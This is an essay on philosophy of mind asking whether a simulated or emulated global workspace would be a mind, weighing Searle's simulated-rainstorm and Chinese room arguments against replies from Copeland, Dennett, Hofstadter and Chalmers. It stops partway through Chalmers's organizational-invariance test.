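# Whether simulating a mind produces one: the simulated-storm objection and emulated global workspaces

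## Simulation, emulation and the global workspace

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a computer simulation of a mind would itself be a mind. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does real sums, and much of the disagreement is about which one a simulated mind resembles. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that it resembles the storm. The usual reply is that minds, unlike storms, process information.

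Whether simulating a mind produces one is hard to settle without a definite account of what a mind does. Global workspace theory is one such account. It explains consciousness by how information moves between the parts of a system, and programmers have already built small systems based on it.

### Simulating, emulating, implementing, duplicating

A *simulation* is a process whose states somebody uses to represent the states of another process as it unfolds. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether the main chip in an old cartridge game console will overheat can build a thermal model on a laptop. The model's numbers change from moment to moment, and the engineer reads them as temperatures on the circuit board, but the model does not enable the laptop to play the console's games. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) stress that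 simulation depends on an observer. On their account, a climate model simulates a storm because people interpret its variables as pressure, temperature and velocity.

*Emulation* means running one system's organization, step for step, on a different machine. For example, a collector who has lost a game console but kept the games can play them on a laptop with an emulator, a program that gives the laptop a counterpart for each of the console's memory locations and registers (the small stores in which a processor keeps the numbers it is working on). Where the console would have added two numbers and put the result in a certain register, the laptop adds the counterparts and puts the result in the counterpart register, and the next instruction then operates on it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took the word from computer science in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report on the prospect of copying a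 human brain into software. They use "simulation" for reproducing a system's outward results, and "emulation" for also reproducing its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

That last qualification matters because a console emulator typically reproduces the original console's behavior instruction by instruction and ignores the individual transistors. The suitable level of detail for a brain is an open question. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes the goal as a runnable model that has a one-to-one relationship to the functions of the real brain, and says it was far beyond the capabilities of the time.

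The terms "simulation" and "emulation" overlap. An emulated console is also a simulation when someone uses it to study the original, so something called a simulation may or may not also be an emulation.

Simulation and emulation both relate one process to another. *Implementation* relates a physical system to a computation, which is an abstract scheme of states with rules for passing from each state to the next. The system's physical states must change as the computation requires, and they must be such that they would have done so under other inputs as well. Kanai and Ma give a toy case with two binary digits, x and y, and a binary input u:

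x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The sign ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which yields 1 when its two terms differ and 0 when they agree. The output is x. If both digits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0. A device that merely plays back 0, 0, 1, 0 matches this run. But if the first input were 0, the computation would yield 0, 0, 0, 0, while the device would still play back 0, 0, 1, 0. The device therefore does not implement the computation, whereas two electronic switches wired to follow the rules do. Similarly, a video of someone playing a console game does not implement the game, since pressing the buttons changes nothing.

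Let δ(s, i) be the state that the computation prescribes after state s and input i, and let f map physical states to computational ones. A system implements the computation if f(p′) = δ(f(p), i) whenever input i takes it from physical state p to physical state p′, for every state and input for which the computation is defined. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers describes this as the causal structure of the system mirroring the formal structure of the computation. By this standard, the console and the collector's laptop both implement the console's instruction set.

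A second console from the same factory is a *duplicate*. It has the same chips, draws the same current and gets just as hot. Searle used "duplication" for producing the thing itself, with its causal powers, rather than only a model of it. Kanai and Ma use the word more narrowly, for a copy that also shares the original's physical constitution. In Searle's sense, a machine made of unfamiliar materials could duplicate a brain if it had the brain's power to produce a mind.

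### Functionalism

Anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is a wedge of wood or a dictionary. Functionalists think that mental states are likewise defined by their causal roles. On their view, pain is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing, distress and efforts to make it stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that, if functionalists are right, creatures with very different bodies could share the same mental states, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. Such creatures would have the same *causal organization*, the pattern of which parts affect which others, and how, regardless of what the parts are made of.

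*Computational functionalism* is the more specific view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Egan reports a parallel thesis about minds in general, which Chalmers calls computational sufficiency: the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. A functionalist can reject both. For example, a functionalist might hold that the causal role of pain includes releasing hormones into the bloodstream, and performing a computation isn't enough to do that. Biological naturalists depart further from the computational view, holding that consciousness depends on causal powers of living or brain-like matter.

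### The global workspace

In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), the psychologist Bernard Baars began by comparing what people do consciously with what they do without awareness. Conscious work is slow and prone to error, as anyone can confirm by consciously working through each step of 9 × 325 ÷ 4. It proceeds one thing at a time, and conscious tasks tend to interfere with one another. Unconscious skills are fast and can run side by side. To say "bah" or "pah", a speaker controls a timing difference of about 20 milliseconds between the vocal cords and the lips, whereas the simplest deliberate reaction takes at best about 100 milliseconds. But each unconscious skill is narrow, so a process that parses grammar is of little use for recognizing faces. By contrast, almost anything can become conscious, and a person can connect any two conscious things, such as a bell and the arrival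 of food.

Baars's first model to explain both sides of this comparison needs only two components. The first is a set of many specialist processes that work in parallel. The second is a *global workspace*, a store of limited capacity to which the specialists compete for access, sometimes in coalitions. The workspace sends the winning content to the specialists at large in a *broadcast*. Baars compares this to an auditorium full of experts who cannot follow one another's jargon but can all see one blackboard. No one directs the experts. Those who can use the current message take it up, and the rest carry on with their own work.

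Suppose somebody is reading in the kitchen when a pan begins to burn. Some processes in their mind are already analysing smells, while others handle print, posture and traffic noise. Once the smell wins the competition for the workspace, its content reaches the processes that produce speech, those that search memory for who left the stove on, and those that plan a way to the pan. These are *consumer processes*, which receive workspace content and use it. Before the smell entered the workspace, it may have had some local effect, but the person could not have mentioned it.

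In Baars's 1988 model, conscious events are the events in the workspace. He offered this as a first approximation and complicated it in later chapters, chiefly by adding unconscious contexts that shape what becomes conscious. Baars and Franklin (2003) more cautiously associate consciousness with a workspace in the brain, a "fleeting memory capacity" whose contents go out to many unconscious networks.

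Baars connected the global workspace with consciousness, but the scheme came from software. *The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002) traces it to the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence. Newell and his co-workers had shown that specialized programs sharing a workspace could solve problems that none of them could solve alone. In one such system, the speech recognizer Hearsay, specialized programs called knowledge sources pooled and challenged one another's guesses about a stretch of sound. Hearsay could understand almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in a normally noisy room.

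Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues later turned the scheme into a hypothesis about neurons. In their version, the specialists are circuits with mostly local connections, and the workspace consists of neurons whose long fibres join distant areas of the cortex. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) ran a computer simulation of such a network, with columns of cortex and thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) arranged in four levels. In a single isolated column, activity died away almost as soon as the stimulus stopped. In the full network, a very short stimulus sent a similarly short pulse up through the levels. But when the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the upper levels sent back enough activity to sustain the lower ones, and the whole assembly stayed active for another 200 to 300 milliseconds.

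This sudden, self-sustaining activity is called *ignition*. It has a threshold, so a slightly longer stimulus can greatly change what follows. It is also exclusive, in that an assembly that has ignited spontaneously can block an incoming stimulus. Dehaene and Changeux offered this as an explanation of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something conspicuous.

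For a real brain, *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists three conditions under which visual information becomes conscious on this theory. Neurons in the visual areas must explicitly represent it. The representation must be strong and lasting enough to reach a second stage of processing, which involves parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Finally, the resulting assembly must ignite. According to the summary in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, ignition in experiments starts roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. (The similar figure from the simulation measures how long the reverberation lasts.)

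### Access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness

The word "consciousness" is ambiguous, and the philosopher Ned Block argued in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) that people who reason about it often slide from one meaning to another. He distinguished two meanings, one of which is *phenomenal consciousness*. This is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as tasting coffee or having a headache. Block concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to it with synonyms and examples.

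Block does define *access consciousness*. A state is access-conscious if having it makes a representation of its content available as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. He considers the three conditions jointly sufficient but doesn't require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. The notion is functional, since whether a content is access-conscious depends on what its representation does in the system that contains it. The same thought may be available now and unavailable an hour later.

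Block's main illustration is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked, they reliably guess whether a grating shown there is horizontal or vertical. The information influences the guess, but the patient cannot use it unprompted. Block borrows the example of a thirsty patient who does not reach for a glass of water in the blind field, though he cautions about how literally to take it. He defines access so that forced guesses like those about the grating do not count. He also finds it plausible that the patients do not experience the stimuli, in which case both kinds of consciousness are missing.

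Broadcast clearly resembles access consciousness, because it makes content available for speech, planning and action. Whether there is more to consciousness than access is a separate question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, notes that some readers take workspace theory to be about access alone.

### From a design to a chip

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, asks what a global workspace looks like when someone tries to build one. There have now been several attempts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions Blum and Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of selection and broadcast, and VanRullen and Kanai's proposal to join separately trained vision and language networks through a shared workspace that translates between them. The most direct approach, as *Does the Workspace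 Do the Work?* (2026) describes it, is to make the specialist modules, the competition and the broadcast explicit components of the system.

A small agent from *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) can show how such a design becomes a running program. The design gives the agent a workspace with a limited number of slots. The agent combines their contents into a summary and broadcasts it to the component that selects actions. A diagram could convey this much, and none of it depends on a particular machine.

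The next layer is the program, a text that specifies the design exactly. The broadcast is a list of 16 numbers, and sending it means passing the list to the code that computes the next action. A program stored on a disk and never run implements nothing, because none of its states change.

The machine that a program runs on directly is often a virtual one. A *virtual machine* has its own registers, memory and instructions, but software on another machine maintains them. For example, the emulated console's registers are locations in the laptop's memory, which the emulator updates. The chip is the bottom layer, where transistors switch in time with a clock. Kanai and Ma's two-digit system spans the virtual-machine and chip layers. They describe a version of it as a virtual machine with one register for x and another for y. They allow the registers to be flip-flops (circuits with two stable states),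 clocked memory cells or some other stable medium, as long as physical causes carry out the reading and writing.

The layers need not resemble one another. Baars remarked that a serial computer can simulate a parallel system by switching rapidly between processes. Specialists that run in parallel in the design may therefore take turns on a single processor, and a broadcast that reaches all of them at once may be a list of numbers in memory that routines read one after another. The bottom layer does not have to be electronic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a program in plain English that a person could follow by hand without knowing the game.

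An emulated workspace belongs to the virtual machine. Its slots, competition and broadcast correspond step for step to those of another system, such as a human brain, while the chip running it is organized differently. The small agent with its 16 numbers implements a workspace design but does not emulate another workspace.

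## Searle's argument from the simulated rainstorm

Searle thought that the program, one of the layers of an emulated workspace, could never produce a mind by itself. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that, on this view, computers help us study the mind as they help us study the weather. Searle took his main example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and that he stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though the story did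 not say so.

Searle's main argument is the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols to one another by shape. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

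### Fires, storms, milk and sugar

After presenting the Chinese room and answering six replies to it, Searle asks why so many people have thought that programs produce minds if they do not. He admits that he does not really know, but says the idea should have looked suspicious from the start, because computers simulate many other things. No one expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighborhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave everybody drenched. A simulation needs only the right inputs and outputs and a program that turns one into the other, and Searle thinks this is as true of love, pain and understanding as of rain.

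At the end of the paper, Searle writes that nobody supposes a computer could produce milk and sugar by simulating the formal sequences in lactation and photosynthesis, yet many people believe in a similar miracle about the mind. He later added that simulating the oxidation of petrol will not run a car and that simulating digestion will not digest a pizza, in passages Copeland collects in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*.

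A simulated fire doesn't burn anything and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so believers in strong AI need to give a reason to treat the mind as an exception. Searle rejects the usual reason, which appeals to information processing, because he thinks the word "information" is ambiguous.

The milk does more than shift the burden. A gland makes milk, and Searle holds that the brain makes mental states in much the same way. He calls them "literally a product of the operation of the brain" and thinks they are as likely as lactation to depend on a specific biochemistry. Anyone who accepts this comparison has already accepted that a mind is the kind of thing a simulation leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle treats *intentionality* as a stuff that the brain secretes. (Intentionality is the property of being about something,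 as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers.)

### The argument in steps

Searle never set out the whole argument in one place, but it can be pieced together as follows:

1. A computer can simulate a fire, a rainstorm, lactation or photosynthesis without burning or drenching anything, and without making milk or sugar.
2. So simulating a process is not, in general, enough to produce it.
3. Programs are purely formal.
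4. Minds have contents, since their states are about things.
5. Formal operations are not enough, by themselves, to give anything content.
6. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for a mind.
7. Brains produce minds through their causal powers, and anything else that produces a mind must have powers equal to the brain's.
8. So a computer simulation of a mind is not a mind, unless the machine has the necessary causal powers for some reason other than its program.

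The first two steps come from the passages about fire, rain, milk and sugar. Steps 3 to 6 follow Searle's 1984 restatement, in which he uses the Chinese room to support step 5. The remark about causal powers comes from the abstract of the 1980 paper.

The slogan that a simulation is not the real thing has a modest and a strong reading. The modest reading is that simulating something is not enough to make a system an instance of it. The strong reading is that a simulation of a mind is never a mind.

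Searle's examples establish only the modest claim that simulations do not always share the properties of what they simulate. One dry computer running a storm model is enough to show this, but no number of dry computers can establish the strong claim that simulations never share those properties. Grinnell College's *Another Objection to the Turing Test* introduces the problem with a painting of a pipe, which is not a pipe. However, a painting of a triangle can be perfectly triangular. Searle's examples might still count as inductive evidence for the strong claim if minds resembled fire and milk in the relevant way, but whether they do is the point in dispute.

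The word "simulation" makes the two claims easy to confuse. Grinnell College cites Copeland's distinction between simulations that lack essential features of the original and simulations that are exactly like it except for the unusual way they were produced. Stage blood is the first kind. Factory-made vitamin C is the second, and Searle would call it a duplicate. A computer model of a storm is clearly like stage blood, but that leaves open whether a mind on a computer would be like stage blood or like the vitamin C.

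Searle sometimes wrote as if this were a matter of logic. Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, quotes him as saying in 2002 that his argument rests on "two absolutely fundamental logical truths", that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication. Logically, "this simulates a mind" does not entail "this is a mind", but logic also allows a simulation to be a duplicate. Damper gives the example of a car whose computer simulates an older mechanical system for controlling the engine. Together with its sensors and effectors, the computer does the same job, adjusting the fuel mixture and timing as the mechanical system did.

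### What Searle adds to the storm

Searle therefore needs the premises about programs and causal powers to reach his conclusion about minds. He calls a program formal, meaning that its rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The same program can therefore run on very different things. Searle borrows the example of a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and adds water pipes, wind machines and an English speaker who knows no Chinese. He thinks it is obvious that none of these would come to understand Chinese by running the program. Mental states, by contrast, are not formal. The belief that it is raining is defined by its content, which people can express in many different sentences and languages.

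One reply is that a running program is a physical process and has effects that no abstract set of rules could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument, which makes this point: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

Searle anticipated something like this in 1980. He conceded that a running program has one causal power, that of producing the next stage of the program. Any other powers belong to the particular machine, and a different machine could run the same program without them. This reveals a weakness in the parody, because a recipe specifies flour and butter while a program specifies no materials. But the power to produce the next stage may be more important than Searle allows. Machines that implement the same program share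 a causal organization, which is what functionalists think matters. Searle has to show that this organization is not enough for a mind, and he can't do that just by pointing out that the materials vary.

Searle says the premise about causal powers is meant to be trivial, since brains can produce minds and anything else that produces a mind must have at least that ability. He does not say which properties of the brain provide it. In Damper's account, the philosopher John Haugeland replied that serious AI is itself a theory about which causal powers matter. The premise excludes computer simulations only if running a program cannot confer the right powers, and Searle argues for that with the Chinese room and its variants.

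The 1980 argument is about understanding, while global workspace theory is about consciousness. Searle later restated his conclusion to cover both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support the broader conclusion, because someone could hold that running a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. Conversely, a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding any language.

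### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Schank's programs worked with stored facts about restaurants and bore little resemblance to a brain. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT put a harder case to Searle. They imagined a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading stories and answering questions about them. The simulation might even use many programs running in parallel, as the brain's processes do. They argued that anyone who denied that the computer understood the stories would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker did.

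This is the case in the 1980 paper closest to an emulated workspace. The machine must answer whatever questions people ask, so it cannot just replay a recording of one speaker's neurons. It also copies the brain synapse by synapse, in more detail than a workspace emulation needs. If Searle is right that the detailed copy understands nothing, a less detailed one is unlikely to understand anything either.

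Searle first calls this an odd reply for a believer in strong AI. He had thought the attraction of strong AI was that people could learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works. He then imagines the man in the room operating an elaborate set of water pipes instead of shuffling symbols, with each connection corresponding to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English program which valves to turn on and off. After all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end of the pipes.

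Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concludes that the program simulates the wrong things about the brain, because it copies the formal structure of the neuron firings but not the brain's causal ability to produce intentional states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the basis for this verdict has shifted. In the Chinese room, Searle answered the questions himself, so he could appeal to his own failure to understand. With the pipes, the man only turns taps, and no one would expect him to learn Chinese from that. The argument now depends on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things. Gottfried Leibniz similarly thought that a visitor inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill would see parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception.

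But the same visitor could walk around inside an enlarged brain and would see no understanding there either, only squirts of neurotransmitter at best. Leibniz could accept that result because he thought machines and other compound things do not perceive, but Searle cannot, because he thinks brains do understand. If failing to see understanding in a brain is no evidence that the brain lacks it, then failing to see it in the pipes is weak evidence that they lack it.

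Searle also has a reply to the claim that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He proposes that the man memorize the whole arrangement and carry out all the neuron firings in his imagination. The entire system is then inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese. This argument works only if no part of a person can do something that the person cannot. Copeland offers a counterexample in which kidnappers run a theorem-proving program on a small area of their victim's cortex. The victim does not understand the formulas he sees on the screen, but part of his brain is proving them.

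Damper calls this sort of scenario wildly imaginative and totally implausible. It is, but so is Searle's, which requires a man to keep track of every synapse in a brain. A far-fetched case can still refute a principle that is supposed to hold without exception, and Searle gives no independent reason to believe the principle.

### A stadium of mathematicians

The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Dneprov (1961), had already imagined a machine made of people who do not know what they are doing. In *The Game*, a Professor Zarubin persuades all 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to play a game in a stadium. They sit in rows, and each receives binary numbers from a neighbor, does a small calculation and passes on the result. Nobody can see the point, and after nearly three hours a student from Saratov walks out.

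The next day, Zarubin reads the delegates a sentence in Portuguese, a language none of them knows, and tells them they have translated it into Russian. They had been acting as a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgians served as the memory unit, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians held the dictionary. The last word should have been "effort" but came out as gibberish because someone had left early.

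Zarubin concludes that machines cannot think, and that even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking "is not the thinking process itself". One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that the players were acting as individual switches or neurons, and that it takes many neurons together to produce a thought. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that no player could conceive of. Golovin sits down, although Zarubin has ridiculed his objection without arguing against it.

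The garbled word shows that the translation depended on what the delegates did, and that the stadium was processing the sentence. The individual delegates' ignorance does not settle whether the whole stadium understood it.

Searle later devised a similar scene, the Chinese gym, to argue against *connectionist networks*, computer models in which many simple units switch one another on and off through connections of different strengths. In the gym, English speakers play the parts of the units and connections. Copeland adds that the players might pass one another green tokens to excite and red tokens to inhibit, with the number of tokens representing the strength of the connection. None of them would learn Chinese this way, but it does not follow that the gym as a whole could not, just as a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has.

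### Copeland's simulation fallacy

Copeland's other criticism turns the rainstorm against Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it from an essay of 2002, and Copeland makes it in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* too. Searle's examples show that the following form of argument is invalid:

- X simulates Y.
- Y has property P.
- Therefore, X has property P.

If X is a computer, Y a storm and P the property of being wet, both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Now swap the conclusion with the premise about Y, and negate both:

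- X simulates Y.
- X does not have property P.
- Therefore, Y does not have property P.

This argument is the contrapositive of the original. An argument and its contrapositive are either both valid or both invalid, so this one is invalid too. If it were valid, the fact that a computer stays dry while running a storm model would prove that storms are dry.

Copeland accuses Searle of confusing a simulation with the thing simulated when he extends the Chinese room argument from Schank's kind of program to networks like those in the brain. Writing in Scientific American (1990), Searle noted that people usually run connectionist networks as programs on ordinary serial computers, and that the man in the room can do by hand whatever a serial computer does. Searle concluded that the network would not understand Chinese, because the man would not come to understand it by doing this. But the man only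 simulates the network, and by Searle's own standard a simulation can lack properties that the thing it simulates has.

The charge fits Searle's argument about the water pipes less well. He reasons that the pipes share the formal structure of the Chinese speaker's brain but do not understand, so that structure cannot be enough for understanding. He does not infer that the brain itself fails to understand. His inference is valid, but the premise that the pipes do not understand is weak, because Searle supports it only with the man's ignorance and the appearance of the pipes.

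Copeland also allows an exception that matters for emulation. An exact simulation of a computational process is that process. If an exact simulation of a computing device does not understand Chinese, neither does the device. Computational functionalists therefore cannot use the simulation fallacy to dismiss a set of pipes that matches the brain's computation step for step. They have to say either that the pipes would understand Chinese or that no pipes could match the brain so closely.

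Copeland gives the latter kind of response to the gym. The network might have as many as a thousand million million connections, and he sees no reason to believe that people with pockets full of tokens could simulate it exactly. If the scenario stipulates that they can, it describes a world so unlike this one that he has no firm intuitions about it. This is a fair response to the gym, but it does not settle the question of principle. A computer, unlike a crowd, might one day manage an exact simulation, and practical limits would then be no reason to put off asking whether it understands.

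Copeland also argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the man in the room may be unable to simulate a brain at all, because the brain might have basic operations that no one could carry out as routine clerical steps. Genuine randomness may be one example, since computers generally only imitate it. Copeland cites a 1994 result by Siegelmann and Sontag that no universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can simulate certain networks whose connection strengths are real numbers. If brains are like these networks, we cannot draw conclusions about them from what Searle's man does. But ordinary computers could not emulate such brains exactly either, so this reply to Searle does little to support the idea that a mind could run on one.

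### What Searle grants

Searle's conclusion is narrower than the rainstorm example suggests. He denies that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. But he considers it obvious that a machine could think, because human beings are thinking machines, and he says the same of an artificial machine with neurons, axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that can be correctly described as running a program, since people fit that description too.

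Searle also allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He calls this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll. When critics suggested that engineers might eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind requires, he objected only that this would no longer be strong AI as he had defined it.

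The strong claim that a simulation of a mind is never a mind therefore goes further than Searle does. On his view, a machine that simulated a mind and also had the right causal powers would have a mind, but because of those powers, not the simulation. The same would apply to an emulated workspace. Searle dismisses stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes as the wrong kind of stuff, but he offers no separate argument about what computer chips are made of.

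It is hard to see how anyone could answer Searle's empirical question. He says that people attribute minds to apes and dogs for roughly two reasons: the animals' behavior makes no sense otherwise, and they are visibly made of stuff similar to ours. Only the first reason would apply to Martians. Searle agrees that the behavior of a robot with a simulated brain would make it rational, even irresistible, to attribute a mind to the robot. But he would stop doing so if he learned that a formal program produced the behavior and that the physical properties of the material were irrelevant.

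## Which things a simulation reproduces

Most of Searle's critics agree with him that a simulated storm is not a real storm. They reply that simulation does reproduce some things, and that a mind is one of them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the calculator as a simple example, since a simulated calculator is a real calculator.

Suppose a weather model on a laptop shows 50 millimetres of rain falling on a town. That much real rain would pour 50 litres of water onto a desk with a surface of one square metre, but the desk under the laptop gets 0 millimetres. Now suppose the same laptop emulates an old pocket calculator, and a waiter uses it to add 15 euros of drinks to a meal costing 27. The emulated calculator adds 7 and 5, keeps the 2 and carries the 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4. The display shows 42, the customer hands over 42 euros, and the bill is paid. Nobody has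 to turn a simulated 42 into a real one. (Some philosophers doubt that any calculator adds, except in the eyes of its users, but the emulated one is no worse off than the original.)

Two examples are not enough to establish a general rule, and Searle's side has examples too. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) adds that a perfect simulation of a kidney does not filter blood. To find out whether a simulation reproduces a mind, we need to know why it reproduces a calculator but not a kidney.

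### Dennett's hurricane

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the point about storms two years before Searle, in *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain* (1978). He says that expecting to get wet near a simulated hurricane would be like cowering before the word "lion". The program takes in descriptions of the weather and returns descriptions of what a hurricane would do. It amounts to a huge set of conditional statements that the programmer derives from a theory of hurricanes.

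Dennett then imagines a similar program for pain. An operator types that an anvil has fallen on somebody's left foot, and the computer prints that the victim is hopping on the right foot, screaming. A skeptic complains that this covers only outward behavior. Dennett adds sentences to the output about nerve fibres, memory and attention, then a statement that there is a pain in the foot, and finally a description of how it throbs and stabs. The skeptic still objects that nothing like pain is happening in the computer. Dennett agrees, and points out that the computer running the hurricane program has no low air pressure inside it either.

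He thinks the skeptic should be asking about machines that do things instead of describing them, such as Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed blocks around on command. But one kind of machine can easily become the other. Dennett rewrites the pain program's output in the first person, sends the spoken words to a separate terminal and replaces the word "tremble" with a flywheel that shakes the whole computer. The program that described a sufferer now controls a crude robot. (He does not conclude that such a robot would suffer. He goes on to argue that the everyday concept of pain is too inconsistent for any robot to satisfy.)

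In a footnote, Dennett admits that some programs are hard to classify. Terry Winograd's language program, for example, moved blocks in an environment that existed only inside the computer. When it put a cube on a table, it could have been performing an action or describing one. An emulated mind is hard to classify for the same reason, since its states could be somebody's thoughts or descriptions of them.

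### Rain on simulated ground

In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), three students argue about Dennett's simulated hurricane. Chris, who studies physics, points out that the floor of the machine room stays dry. Sandy, a philosophy student, replies that a detailed enough program could include people on the ground, who would experience the wind and rain as we do. To see the flood, an outsider would need "computational glasses", a way of reading the structures in the computer's memory. Chris answers that a simulated hurricane isn't wet, even if it seems wet to simulated people.

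Sandy is right that the dry floor is an unfair test. Rain wets only what it falls on, so a real storm over Florida doesn't wet a desk in Oslo, and simulated rain falls on simulated ground. Suppose the model stores a number for the moisture in each patch of soil, and the storm raises one of these numbers from 12 percent to 31. The change in the rain variable caused the change in the soil variable, so the computer reproduces part of the storm's causal pattern, although it contains no more water than before.

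The simulated people don't help Sandy's case. Saying that they experience the storm assumes that a simulated mind can have experiences, which the argument was supposed to establish. If they experience nothing, nobody in the simulation feels wet.

Some effects of a simulated system stay inside the simulation, while others reach the outside world. Simulated rain can wet only simulated ground, but an emulated calculator can work out a real bill, because people can use the number whatever device displays it. A mind has effects of both kinds. Some mental states cause other mental states, and some cause speech and movement. An emulated mind could produce real speech and movement if it controlled a robot.

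Sandy admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, then wavers when imagining a simulation of every atom. Sandy is more interested in thought, and argues that because billions of physically different brains can all think, what matters is an abstract pattern they share, and the same pattern in a new medium would be thinking too. The differences among brains don't establish this. Millions of physically different cows all make milk, but they all use mammary glands, and the differences among cows don't show that the glands are unnecessary.

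Pat, a biology student, asks how anyone could tell whether a computer had the same pattern. Sandy proposes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Chris objects that this tests only outward behavior.

### Controlling a refinery

Dennett mockingly titled his commentary on Searle's 1980 paper *The milk of human intentionality*. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he complained, like Pylyshyn, that Searle sometimes seemed to treat intentionality as a fluid that the brain secretes. Dennett preferred to think about control. A computer connected to an oil refinery really controls the refinery, rather than simulating control of it.

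According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program running on a chip could in principle duplicate the brain's control over a body. Dennett asked what other causal powers the brain might need to have a mind, and where their effects would show up. If those effects were physical, outsiders should be able to detect them, but they would make no difference to anything the person said or did.

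Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can work on quite different internal principles and still pull the same train at the same speed. Likewise, he argued, two systems could behave identically even if only one had a mind. He also denied thinking of mental states as a fluid and compared them instead to the liquidity of water, which is caused by the molecules and is a feature of the water as a whole.

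The locomotive comparison is a good answer to anyone who judges minds by behavior alone, but a weaker one to someone who proposes to emulate a brain. An emulation has working parts that correspond to those of the original, while nothing in an electric locomotive corresponds to the boiler, valves and pistons of a steam engine.

Liquidity is evidence against the idea that simulations reproduce all high-level properties. It is a property of water as a whole, not of single molecules, but nobody can pour simulated water into a glass. So even if minds are high-level features of brains, as both Searle and Dennett think, a simulation might not reproduce them.

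### Chalmers's test

Chalmers proposed a way to sort these cases in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, and defended the underlying view at length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He calls a property an *organizational invariant* if it survives every change that preserves a system's causal organization. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, and replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, such as swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one.

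Most properties are not organizational invariants, meaning that they can change while a system's causal organization stays the same. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal organization it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. Replacing the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter can preserve the pattern of causes, but the result is not a tube of toothpaste.

The test works as follows:

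1. A system M has a property P.
2. E emulates M, so E has the same causal organization as M at some level of detail.
3. P is an organizational invariant at that level, so anything with M's organization has P.
4. Therefore, E has P.

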